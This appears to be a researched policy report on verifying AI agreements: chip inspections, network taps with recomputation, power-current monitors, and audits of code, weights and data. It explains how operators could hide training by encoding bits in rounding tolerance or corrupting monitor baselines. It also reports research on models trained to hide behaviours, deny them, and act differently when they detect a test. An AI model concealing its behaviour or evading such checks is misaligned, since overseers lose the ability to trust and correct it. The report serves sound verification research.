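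Rearranging the earlier formula shows that inspectors need to check about log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q) chips, where p is the desired chance of detection and q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds incriminating evidence. To find q, they multiply the share of the owner's chips that the run would need by the chance that a participating chip recorded at least one fingerprint.

Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would have to check to detect a training run of about 10^25 FLOP, which needs at least 314 H100s for a year. For a 90 percent chance of detection, they must check 771 chips a year if the owner has 100,000, and about 77,200 if the owner has 10 million, because the 314 chips are then a much smaller share of the total. Larger runs are easier to catch. For a run of about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, 60 checks a year are enough if the owner has 100,000 chips.

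A cheat gains little by training more slowly on fewer chips, because the run then lasts through more rounds of inspection. A cheat could gain more by splitting the run among several owners, each contributing a few chips. To counter this, Shavit proposes treating all owners as one and sampling from the whole world's stock of chips.

Shavit estimated that inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year to detect a run of 10^25 FLOP in a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, the job would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would cut the work to about a tenth. But if the world's computing capacity doubled every nine months, growth would cancel that reduction in two and a half years.

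The estimate also depends on trustworthy activity logs, and many of the chips already sold lack the security features to keep them.

### Access in place of unfinished technology

Inspectors could start work well before chips can securely transmit information about their own location and condition. Servers around the world could roughly locate a chip by timing its replies to their signals, because the delay depends on the distance. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could make another device reply in its place. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought it would take at least two years to develop chips that could withstand such an attack by a state, whereas inspectors could start counting chips within a year. Until secure chips exist, a camera pointed at an ordinary chip can reveal tampering that a tamper-proof casing would prevent.

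The argument assumes that governments will grant access. Scher and Thiergart assumed worldwide political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they have low confidence in most of their estimates. Later assessments agree that the technology is not the obstacle. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, give periodic inspections and continuous monitoring of data centres their highest readiness rating, and location tracking built into chips their lowest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable".

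However, the same paper cites a warning from earlier work on AI audits that the most demanding level of audit is not yet feasible. Such an audit would combine short-notice visits with destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring designed to catch active deception. Inspectors could therefore start soon at a site whose owner has little to hide, but they are less prepared for a state that has spent years planning to deceive them.

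Inspectors with access to a data centre need the least verification technology when an agreement requires chips to be off. The operator disconnects the building from the grid and from its backup supply. Inspectors can confirm this by reading power meters, checking any generators on the site and perhaps taking thermal images. If only some servers have to stop, inspectors or cameras can watch those. Scher and Thiergart suggest taking the chips out of their racks and stacking them on a table, where they have no power, cooling or network.

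Inspectors can be sure that a chip without power is computing nothing, even if they haven't seen any code. The draft treaty uses this as a fallback: if inspectors can't establish by other means that chips are doing only permitted work, the owner has to switch them off. Inspectors then have to keep checking that the chips stay off, since the owner can switch them back on. Switching chips off during a pause would also remove the need to tell training from inference, but customers would lose their AI services, and cutting power to a whole building would stop any unrelated computers in it.

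### Inspecting chip factories

Visits to chip factories help inspectors establish how many chips they need to account for. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could estimate a factory's maximum output from its floor area and its number of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced of these machines. If an agreement required certain security features on each chip, inspectors could also check samples from the production line for those features.

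The draft treaty would have inspectors follow each new chip from fabrication through packaging and assembly until it reaches a declared data centre. Production would stop wherever they could not do this. Scher and Thiergart counted fewer than 20 plants making such chips in 2024, few enough to keep the task manageable. But factory inspections cannot account for chips that left before inspectors arrived. The number of plants may also grow, because China is expanding its chip industry.

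Showing that a factory has closed is easier than showing that it is following the rules. Barnett and colleagues judge that a shutdown can already be verified, since satellite images and electricity use would reveal most activity, but they think inspections of working factories still need significant effort.

### Objections to visits

Inspectors who visit a site can see what equipment it has but can learn little about what it computes. They can count its chips, though, and the number of chips limits how much computing the site can do. A site with 1,000 of the chips in the earlier example can supply 365,000 chip-days in a year, about an eighth of what the 10^26 FLOP run requires. Inspectors could clear such a site on the count alone if they were sure it wasn't working with other sites. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will learn to train large models across many small data centres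 with little loss of efficiency, in which case small sites need checking too.

Inspectors can also check the cables between chips. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry a chatbot's answers but not the constant exchange of data that a large training run needs. Inspectors could confirm this arrangement through visits and cameras, without access to any code. But the slow connections might hamper legitimate work with images and video, and better methods of distributed training could get around them. Inspectors need continuous monitoring to learn what the chips are doing.

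Sampling deals with much of the difficulty of searching large data centres, but critics can also object that there are too many of them. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 7,700 H100s each, and many of these contain no AI chips. The draft treaty would begin with clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day and take up to two years to reach the smallest. It would move small clusters into shared buildings, where their owners could still use them remotely. This answers the objection well for an agreement about the largest training runs, but poorly for the draft's own threshold of 16 chips, since according to the draft even clusters of about 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

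A more serious worry is that inspectors might spy or commit sabotage. A visiting engineer could learn how a company connects its chips, and someone who handles a server could damage it or plant a device. Shavit's proposal would keep inspectors out of the building. The owner would remove the storage drives from the selected servers and send the servers to a neutral site for examination. Under the draft treaty, both the inspected country and the one requesting a challenge inspection would have to approve the inspectors, and sensitive sites could rely more on automated checks. But these protections also make cheating easier. If the owner's staff fetch the servers, for example, someone has to watch the whole journey to make sure they don't substitute others. Technical ways to protect secrets might ease this conflict between secrecy and verification.

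Even with such protections, owners and governments may refuse. The draft treaty notes that American companies already undergo close inspection. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and slaughterhouses may not operate without federal inspectors present. These examples support inspections by a company's own government, but they are weak evidence that a state would admit a rival's inspectors. To persuade states to do so, the draft relies on letting countries that accept monitoring keep using and buying AI chips.

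Shavit argues that refusing an inspection would be a sign of guilt, as it is in a financial audit. That is reasonable for a company with ordinary commercial data centres. It is less convincing for a state, which might close a site to foreigners to hide a violation or to protect unrelated military secrets.

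## How can monitoring show what the chips are doing?

To find out what chips are computing, checkers have to examine the data that pass in and out of them, or physical traces such as the electric current they draw. The data show exactly which model produced which answer, but they also contain customers' conversations and trade secrets. Measuring the current reveals much less confidential information but leaves more doubt about what the chips were doing.

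Designs that use the data mostly follow the same steps. The data centre's operator declares what its chips compute, while devices on the network cables make a record that the operator can't alter afterwards. Checkers then pick a small random sample of the declared computations, and trusted computers repeat them from the same inputs. Matching results confirm the sampled declarations, and the operator has to explain any mismatch.

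### From the network cable to the verdict

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft on the online forum LessWrong, describes one of the most detailed designs. The design is for an agreement between rivals such as the United States and China. It assumes the worst case, in which the operator works with its own government to cheat and the checkers want to steal the operator's secrets. It needs no new kind of AI chip, so engineers could add it to existing data centres.

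Suppose a customer sends a question to a chatbot. A group of a few hundred chips handles the question, and data can enter or leave this group only through cables with network taps on them. The check then works like this:

1. A glass splitter in the cable copies the light that carries the data, and the copy goes to a very simple device. The device turns each batch of data into a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal what they contain.
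2. The tap sends only the hashes to the checkers. The operator stores the data itself. It also receives a copy of everything the tap sends, to make sure that nothing else is leaking out.
3. The operator lists what the hashes stand for. It might state, for example, that a certain stretch contains a permitted model's answer to one customer.
4. The checkers choose some of the hashes at random. The operator has to feed the matching data into a sealed set of computers inside the data centre.
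5. These computers confirm that the data match the hashes, run the declared model on the same question, and compare the new answer with the recorded one. They also check that the model is on a permitted list and that the job was not training.
6. Only the verdict leaves the building.

If the operator can't produce data that match a hash, it fails the check. If the data match but the new answer differs, the declaration may have been false or a machine may have malfunctioned, so the two sides investigate.

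The sealed computers handle the operator's most valuable secrets and also check whether it has cheated, so neither side can let the other supply them alone. A manufacturer can hide a flaw so deep in a chip that even an electron microscope would probably miss it. According to the draft, nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. The draft calls for at least three sets of computers from different suppliers, including one the operator trusts, one the checkers trust and one a third party trusts. A verdict leaves the room only if all the sets produce the same one. The two sides then need to examine only simple parts together, such as the glass splitters and the one-way cables.

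Harack and colleagues instead propose putting narrow-purpose verification hardware in ordinary data centres and creating one further data centre, verified by both sides, where computers could analyse sensitive records without disclosing them. A device with one small job is easier to examine than a general-purpose computer. The two governments could also concentrate on one site, perhaps on neutral ground, instead of guarding a sealed room in every data centre. But sensitive data might then have to leave the operator's building, which the LessWrong design does not allow even for encrypted data, and the joint site would be an obvious target for spies. Zero-knowledge proofs, the subject of Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), might one day make shared computers unnecessary.

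### How much a random sample can show

Repeating every computation would roughly double the amount of computing, so these designs repeat only a sample. As with counting chips, the confidence a sample gives depends on its size and hardly at all on the size of the site. In the LessWrong draft's example, a fleet of 200,000 chips answers about 17 billion requests a day. If checkers recompute 3,000 random requests and find nothing wrong, they can be 95 percent confident that no more than 0.1 percent of the declarations were false.

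For a rule about large training runs, this is strong evidence. A tenth of a percent of 200,000 chips is 200 chips, which would take about 40 years to finish the 10^26 FLOP run from the earlier example. The calculation assumes that a false declaration covers no more computing than a true one. If it covered more, an operator could hide a lot of work behind a few false declarations, so checkers should sample in proportion to chip time rather than the number of requests.

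The same result is much weaker evidence that a ban on certain uses is being followed. A tenth of a percent of 17 billion daily requests is 17 million, more than enough for a secret propaganda campaign. Checkers could take a larger sample, but they would also need to judge what each request was for. The draft suggests that AI "inspector agents" could read the sampled requests inside the sealed computers. These agents would sometimes misjudge an innocent request, an error that doesn't arise when a computer only compares two answers.

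### Why repeating a computation can give a different answer

Recomputation would be simple if chips always gave the same answer to the same sum. But they round each result to a limited number of digits, so the order of the steps can matter. Take a machine that keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

- If it starts with 100, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100. Adding the other 0.4 again gives 100.
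- If it starts with the two small numbers, it gets 0.8. Adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

AI chips add up thousands of numbers at a time, and they may group them differently depending on how many customers' requests they process together. Different groupings can produce tiny rounding differences. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, picking each piece from candidates with different scores. If two candidates score almost the same, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from that choice. In models made up of many specialised parts, rounding can also send a piece of work to a different part, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a research meeting by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI.

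One remedy is to allow for small rounding differences. The checkers' computer goes through the recorded answer and tests, at each word, whether the declared model could have chosen that word given such differences. Because the computer follows the recorded answer instead of writing a new one, an early difference doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison. Over a long answer, statistical tests can distinguish harmless rounding from a different model or a version of the declared model that uses less computing power.

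A tolerance also lets a dishonest operator hide information in the output. Suppose that at one word in a hundred, the test would accept either of two words. The operator could use each such choice to send one bit, a 0 or a 1. A site that produces a million words a second could then send out 10,000 hidden bits a second, or about 108 megabytes a day. At that rate, it would take 25 years to send out a model with a trillion one-byte weights, but only seconds to send a page of text.

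The LessWrong draft therefore favours exact replay. The operator records everything that affects the rounding: the type of chip, the weights, the software version, how it divides the work among chips, and the number of requests in each batch. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the operator has to log just one extra value as it goes. The sealed computers can then add the numbers in the same order and get the same result to the last digit.

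A reader of the draft objected that exact replay demands much more than it seems to. All the software in the data centre would have to behave predictably, and any update could stop it from doing so. This would slow down honest users as well as cheats and give both a reason to move their work to unmonitored chips. The draft's author replied that predictable results are already normal for inference, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek's inference code for its V4 model is fully predictable. The critic accepted this for inference but not for training, and the draft gives no comparable example for training.

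### Work that nobody declared

Recomputation tests the work an operator declares. It doesn't show that the chips did nothing else in between. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a post on the same forum, lists three measures and argues that at least one of them has to work before checks on inference would slow training substantially:

- Checkers can account for more than 95 percent of what the chips compute.
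- They wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, so that a hidden training run keeps losing its progress.
- They recompute outputs so thoroughly that hidden channels have less than 0.01 percent of the capacity.

The post's author knew of no prototype that met any of these thresholds. The first threshold also leaves a gap at a very large site. If checkers can account for 95 percent of the work of 100,000 chips, the remaining 5 percent equals the work of 5,000 chips, which could finish the 10^26 FLOP run in about 19 months.

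Checkers can prove that a memory is empty by filling it completely with random data and then asking for randomly chosen pieces back within a short time. If the machine returns them all, it had no room for anything else. The LessWrong draft estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of chips, and hours for any storage drives inside the servers. Data centres could keep the drives outside the monitored group, but even tens of minutes is far too long for a procedure that must be repeated every few minutes.

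An operator would also have to get hidden results out of the building, and could try to send them past the taps as radio signals or fluctuations in the power supply. The draft proposes shielding, filters and deliberate noise, which by its estimate could keep such leaks below a few thousand bits a second but not stop them entirely.

### Measuring the current

Checkers can also measure a chip's electricity use instead of inspecting its data. A sensor around the chip's power cable picks up rapid changes in the current, which differ between tasks. For example, a chip mostly does arithmetic when it reads a long prompt, but spends more time moving data to and from memory when it writes an answer. Training repeats a cycle that ends with updating the model's weights. These measurements give only a rough picture, which *AViD Workshop 2026* counts as an advantage where the parties are most worried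 about leaking commercial secrets.

The obvious method is to record examples of training and of permitted work, and fit a program that tells them apart. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) describes recordings of 17 AI models on a single Nvidia H200 chip, with each model run normally and trained in three ways. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that Gargiulo and Kulp's program identified training with 97 percent accuracy in kinds of models missing from its examples. The program did worse when the operator disguised training in a way missing from the examples. It detected only 48 to 88 percent of training hidden by one such disguise, although a second test raised this to at least 98 percent.

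Kimpson, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, tried the reverse approach, which Scher and Thiergart had described earlier. The checkers record only permitted work and treat anything that looks different as suspicious, so they don't need to guess in advance how an operator might disguise training.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 chip while it sat idle, ran a small language model, trained the model openly, and trained it with the training disguised in five different ways. Kimpson divided the recordings into five-second windows and described the current in each with 25 measurements. A statistical model, fitted only to idling and inference, then scored how unusual each window was. Kimpson used a second recording of permitted work to set the threshold for suspicion, choosing the score that 5 percent of its windows exceeded.

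The method flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows that contained prohibited training, including disguised training. It also flagged 0.6 percent of windows in which the chip was answering requests and 0.1 percent of those in which it was idle. Kimpson measured the detection rates on recordings from the development stage, so they are somewhat less convincing than results from fresh data.

A second test, using recordings from a separate day, was closer to real monitoring. The monitor checked a new five-second window every second and raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows were suspicious. Kimpson hid episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, among declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 episodes, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. That median excludes 47 episodes that began when an alarm was already on. The monitor raised one false alarm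 in 8.8 hours of declared work. The test covered only one of the five disguises.

### When the reference recording is wrong

All these results depend on an honest recording of permitted work. The operator controls the chip during the recording, so it could corrupt the data. Kimpson tested what happens if the operator secretly trains a model while the checkers think they are recording permitted work. When training made up about 5 percent of the recording that sets the threshold, the monitor stopped detecting the best-disguised training run. It raised no extra false alarms, so nothing would have warned the checkers that it had failed.

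An honest mistake can have the same effect. In one test, Kimpson set the threshold with a recording of an idle chip but left idling out of the data for the statistical model. Idling then looked very unusual, which pushed the threshold so high that the monitor missed all 188 episodes. When Kimpson left idling out of both recordings, the alarm was on for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle, so the failure was obvious.

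Checkers can look for silent failures by running known training and seeing whether the monitor flags it. This test would have exposed the honest mistake, since the faulty monitor flagged only 0.17 percent of open training, while a working one flagged all of it. But it would have missed the operator's sabotage, because the corrupted monitor still caught more than 99 percent of open training and failed only on the disguised kind. Kimpson therefore recommends test cases that resemble permitted work as closely as the hidden training would. Checkers also have to watch the recordings being made and spread them over several days. A monitor based on a single day's recordings wrongly flagged 29 percent of the same inference work on other days.

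Even a correct alarm shows only that the chip did something the operator hadn't declared. In Kimpson's tests, ordinary scientific computing set off the alarm almost continuously. An operator that starts serving a new model without telling the checkers might set it off too. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads inspectors to ask questions rather than immediately make an accusation.

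Programs that learn from examples of training avoid some of these problems but have others. Kimpson ran two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's program on the new recordings. The version that had learned from both open and disguised training detected every disguised run in this comparison but misclassified all prompt reading as training. The other version rarely made that error but missed the hardest of these runs completely.

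### What one false alarm means for 100,000 chips

One false alarm in 8.8 hours sounds like very few, but a large data centre has many chips. If each had its own sensor and the same alarm rate, a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour:

- 1 alarm ÷ 8.8 hours ≈ 0.114 alarms per chip per hour
- 0.114 × 100,000 chips ≈ 11,000 alarms per hour

If each took five minutes to resolve, about 950 people would have to be at work around the clock.

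The true rate could be very different, because this estimate rests on a single alarm. If alarms occur at random, one alarm in 8.8 hours is consistent with a rate anywhere from about one every two weeks to one every hour and a half. For 100,000 chips, that is about 300 to 63,000 alarms an hour.

The uncertainty is even greater for busy chips. The chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours, including when the false alarm occurred. It ran inference for only 28.5 minutes, without a false alarm. Kimpson calculates that the rate during inference could still be as high as 6.3 an hour. At that rate, 100,000 busy chips would produce 630,000 false alarms an hour. The actual rate may be close to zero, but half an hour of data is too little to tell.

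Longer tests could settle this. If inspectors can deal with ten false alarms a day from a site with 100,000 chips, each chip can average at most one every 10,000 days. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is that low, researchers would have to monitor 1,000 chips for 30 days without a false alarm.

Checkers could also ignore isolated alarms. The 10^26 FLOP run occupied 29,000 chips for 100 days, so it should set off thousands of alarms at once. If each chip gave a false alarm 0.1 percent of the time, about 100 of the 100,000 would be in alarm at any moment. A rule that called inspectors only when more than 1,000 chips were in alarm would easily distinguish the run from false alarms, and a run that stayed below 1,000 chips would take eight years. But the rule works only if false alarms happen independently. A software update could change the current in every chip on the same morning, and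 Kimpson's results from different days suggest that smaller changes may be enough. Kimpson didn't test several chips together, so we don't yet know how well the rule would work.

The two kinds of monitoring could also support each other. Checkers could use an alarm to choose which hour of declared work to recompute, and if the results matched, they could dismiss the alarm without a visit. Kimpson cites related research in which power measurements put a much tighter limit on hidden computing once checkers could also rerun the declared work.

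False alarms can also weaken deterrence, which the LessWrong draft relies on. It assumes that a government that wants to cheat secretly can't risk being caught even once. A critic of the draft replied that this works only if an alarm means cheating. If the checkers get used to harmless alarms, they will dismiss a real one too, so a cheat doesn't have to avoid detection. The draft's author accepts that the parties need an agreed procedure for tracing each alarm to a fault or a violation, but has not designed one.

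### Checking inference only, or training as well

Researchers disagree about how much of this monitoring to aim for first. Inference-only verification tests a state's claim that its chips are only serving customers. Most of those chips could also train models, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's work notes, so a rival can't take the claim on trust. Training verification would also examine training runs, for example to confirm that they stay below an agreed number of FLOP.

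*AI 2040*, a proposal for slowing down AI development, recommends starting with verification of inference. According to *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, the United States and China would first declare their computing infrastructure. The whole world would then temporarily stop training new models, probably with checks that chips were running only inference. Data centres could keep serving customers during the pause, and training would resume later under verification.

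The main argument for this order is that inference is much easier to check. Each answer depends on fixed weights and a fairly small input, so a computer can repeat it in isolation. In training, every step changes the weights, and the next step starts from the result. To repeat one step from the middle of a run, checkers need a copy of the weights and other values from that moment, which can fill terabytes. The chips in a large run also exchange huge amounts of data, so taps would have to surround the entire cluster or sample from extremely fast internal cables. Companies also have their own reasons to develop inference checks, since customers and auditors want to know which model they are really using.

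Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting all or most of the technical and political effort into this approach, but doesn't consider it useless. Lui says training verification is arguably harder but would allow some training to continue, and doesn't call for going straight to it.

That advantage strongly affects what governments might sign. A state has to give up more for a complete pause than for a cap on training or a duty to declare it. If nobody could verify training by the time a pause was due to end, governments would have to extend it or let training resume without monitoring. Starting with inference makes sense for an emergency pause, but researchers would have to work on training verification at the same time for the pause to end in an orderly way.

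The agreement in Daley's example permits large training runs as long as each side declares them, so inference checks alone could never verify it. The checks would still narrow the search for undeclared runs. If the operator of 100,000 chips can prove that 80,000 of them only serve customers, checkers could concentrate on the other 20,000, which would need about 145 days to complete a 10^26 FLOP run.

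Training can also include inference. In reinforcement learning, a common way to improve models, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the developer uses the scores to adjust the model's weights. Making the attempts is inference, and it can take up much of the computing. If a rule allowed only inference, a declared data centre might make the attempts openly while a much smaller hidden one adjusted the weights. To prevent this, the rule would have to ban training and also limit what permitted models may produce and who may receive it.

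Company commitments could rely on simpler records. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company log all its computing and publish how much goes into making its models more capable. In their illustration, a company cuts that share from 66 to 20 percent. They think the basic logs would be too easy to manipulate, but argue that stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. That is accurate enough to confirm such a large cut but not to rule out a single forbidden run, because 6 percent of 100,000 chips could complete the example run of 10^26 FLOP in 16 months.

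### How ready the techniques are

Network taps are the most mature part of the system. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 devices to copy and timestamp trading data in Frankfurt, and telephone companies use taps for legal surveillance. But these taps don't have to withstand sabotage by a state. Nobody has yet built the simple, hardened device that the LessWrong draft calls for to remove hidden signals from the traffic. The engineering company Amodo Design is still studying whether taps can handle the fastest cables inside data centres.

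Recomputing inference works in prototypes. The LessWrong draft describes a prototype that reproduced the exact results of Qwen3 4B, a small language model, and a researcher at Harvard presented another at the AViD workshop in May 2026. The workshop's summary concludes that many techniques are not yet ready for large-scale use, and lists verifying training as a task for future research. Both studies of current sensing measured one chip at a time. Gargiulo and Kulp covered 17 models, while Kimpson used one small model and disguises that did not adapt to the detector. The jointly trusted data centre is still only a proposal, though Harack and colleagues think a few years of serious effort could make it possible.

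If governments agreed to stop AI training today, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites, as David (in Somerville) argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026). Better monitoring would let them switch the data centres back on.

### Cost and the operator's control of the site

Nobody has built a complete system, so the available cost figures are targets. The target in the LessWrong draft is less than 10 percent of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 percent. If chips cost $30,000 each, 100,000 of them cost $3 billion, and 1 percent of that is $30 million, or $300 per chip. That sum would have to cover the taps, the sealed computers, the shielding and the people who guard them. Checkers recompute only a small sample, so they need few sealed computers. Guards and inspectors may cost more over time, especially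 if false alarms are common.

The operator owns the building, chooses the software, lays the cables and supplies the power, so it could tamper with the monitoring even if the equipment were cheaper. It could run an extra cable around a tap, or swap a sensor when nobody is looking. The draft therefore requires continuous monitoring of the building's perimeter, the people who enter and the taps' cables, with random inspections of the devices. Kimpson likewise assumes that the operator can't touch the sensor and that the checkers control how the reference recording is made.

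Monitoring can't replace inspectors at the site. It can show them what the chips compute, but only while the host lets someone guard the equipment. If the host sent the guards away, hashes and current readings might keep arriving, but the checkers would no longer know whether the data covered all the chips in the building.

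## What does access to code, weights and training data reveal?

To check a developer's promise to keep dangerous data out of a model's training, inspectors need the developer's code, data and records, and the model itself. Monitoring a data centre can't show whether the developer kept that promise. Most research on this kind of access concerns companies that give it to an auditor or regulator, but Wasil and colleagues propose developer inspections under agreements between states, and these could also cover training records and code.

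*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outsiders' access to source code, training data and internal test results as "currently highly limited". Unless a law gives inspectors the right to see more, the developer decides what they can see.

### What each kind of material can show

Suppose a company promises its government to leave detailed information about dangerous viruses out of a model's training data. An inspector could ask for six kinds of material:

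| Material | What it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Whether the developer wrote the promised filter into the training process | Whether this code produced the released model, and how that model behaves |
| Logs and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) | How much computing the run took and, together with the data, whether the recorded steps really happened | Training that the developer left out of the records |
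| Training data | Whether the set contains banned, private or copyrighted material | Whether the developer also used another set |
| Weights | What the model can do, including abilities that ordinary questions don't bring out | Exactly which data produced it, and whether customers get the same model |
| Code around the deployed model | Whether filters, usage logs and access limits are in place | What the model would do without them |
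| Internal documents | Whether staff ran the promised tests and what managers did about the results | Anything that staff recorded falsely or not at all |

A deployed model comes with more than its weights. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) lists the operator's standing instructions to the model, the document stores it searches and the settings that connect it to other tools. An operator can change what users get by changing any of these, without altering the weights.

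Internal documents are most useful for checking promises about conduct, such as a promise to hold back any model that fails a test. For the promise about viruses, they mainly help the inspector decide where to look in the data.

### The ladder of access

Auditors usually rank access to a model by how far inside it they can look. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, describe these levels:

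- With black-box access, the auditor sends the model questions and reads its answers.
- With grey-box access, the auditor also sees some of the internals. These might be the probability of each possible next word, or some of the activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes on the way to an answer.
- With white-box access, the auditor can examine all the weights and activations. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples.

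"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" puts code, data and documents in a separate category from the model, called "outside-the-box" access, because an auditor could have either one without the other.

Definitions of grey-box access differ. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) includes fine-tuning, while *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* includes logs and instructions but none of the model's internals. A company could therefore promise grey-box access and deliver much less than an inspector expected, so an agreement should list the permitted tests by name.

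Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and can easily miss a fault that only a rare phrase triggers. They also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses to discuss a dangerous virus, the model may contain no information about it, or it may contain a great deal that a filter blocks. And a developer that knows the test questions can adjust those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

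White-box access helps with each of these problems. Auditors can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a forbidden answer, instead of relying on trial and error. They can also check the model's activations for signs that it represents a particular concept.

Fine-tuning is especially useful for checking the promise about viruses. Developers often train a finished model to suppress dangerous knowledge, but a few hundred steps of further training can usually bring it back. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead filtered such material out of the training data in *Deep Ignorance*, and their models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. If an auditor can revive the knowledge within a few hundred steps, the developer probably suppressed it after training rather than excluding it from the training data.

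### What later research adds

Some later work supports the case for deeper access. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) reports substantial bias inside language models in cases where tests of inputs and outputs showed little. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites a contest in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. Because the successful team had both weights and data, the contest doesn't show how much the weights contributed.

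Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) got a result in *AuditBench* that seems to point the other way. They trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a particular country, and to deny them when asked. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. When the agent could only chat with the model, one of the guesses was right in 35.5 percent of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58 percent without access to the model's internals. It used a second AI to write many opening passages, which the model continued as plain text, outside its usual role as an assistant. Tools that read or altered the model's activations did worse, and on some kinds of model they hardly helped.

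This weakens the case for opening up a model's internals, but less than it might seem. The agent often failed to make good use of what the internal tools found. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't let it fine-tune the model or use calculated inputs, both of which are central to the argument for white-box access. Their best tool also requires prompting the model in a way that an ordinary chat window doesn't allow.

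Goyal and colleagues conclude that the value of deeper access depends on what the auditor is checking for. They trained small programs to carry out three kinds of audit, and varied each program's size, number of queries and depth of access to the model. More queries and a larger program helped more than deeper access in measuring whether a model favoured one group of people over another. Access to one layer of activations gave most of the benefit in detecting lies by four large language models. But deep access was decisive in catching a dishonest developer who passed off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. A developer could therefore offer a fairness auditor more queries in place of deeper access. This works badly if the inspector suspects the developer of falsifying answers, as inspectors in a verification scheme often will.

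Auditors need to be able to query a system even if they can see its code, weights and training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats query access as the minimum for an informative audit, because queries test the actual system and work regardless of how it is built.

### Why reading the code is not enough

A reviewer can often work out what ordinary software will do by reading its code, because programmers wrote the rules it follows. Training code does not contain such rules for the model's behaviour, which depends heavily on the examples used in training.

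The same code can produce models with different abilities. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models that learn patterns in the building blocks of proteins, changing the data but keeping the design and number of training steps the same. When viral proteins were left out of the data, the largest model became clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses but did about as well as before on other proteins. A reviewer who saw only the shared training code could not have told the two versions apart.

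A model may also detect a test and behave differently, which Goyal and colleagues call being "eval-aware". Training can produce this behaviour without anyone programming it. An inspector who suspects it has to test the model itself, ideally in conditions that look like ordinary use.

According to Casper and colleagues, Google said in 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code. They call the claim unsubstantiated. It is plausible for performance, but many commitments concern how a developer made the model, and testing the model's answers can't establish whether a filter ran on the training data. Code can also settle some narrow questions about a deployed system, such as whether it keeps usage logs or sends suspected testers to a different model.

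### Checking a promise to exclude dangerous biology data

Some developers already exclude data of this kind. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the training data for the biology model Evo 2 leave out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, and the data for ESM3-open, another biology model, leave out a large set of viral proteins.

An inspector would first need an exact definition of what the developer excluded from the training data. Maiwald and colleagues used six nested definitions, from all viral proteins and their close relatives down to influenza A alone. A company that removed only the narrowest group could truthfully say it had filtered out dangerous viruses.

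The inspector would next examine the filter and the data. O'Brien and colleagues built a filter that first searches each document for suspicious terms on a list. About 92 percent of documents pass at this stage. A small AI model scores the rest, and the filter removes those that score above a cut-off. The inspector would ask for the list, the scoring model and the cut-off, then run the filter on documents it should catch.

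The inspector would also draw random documents from the data that remained. If one in 10,000 of these is dangerous, the inspector needs about 30,000 for a 95 percent chance of drawing at least one dangerous document. Biologists could not read that many in a short visit, so software would have to screen them first.

Finally, the inspector would compare the data and code with the checkpoints, and the last checkpoint with the model that customers use. If everything matches, the inspector has good evidence that the filter ran and that the declared data produced these weights. The filter may still have missed some documents, and the developer may have added a little undeclared data.

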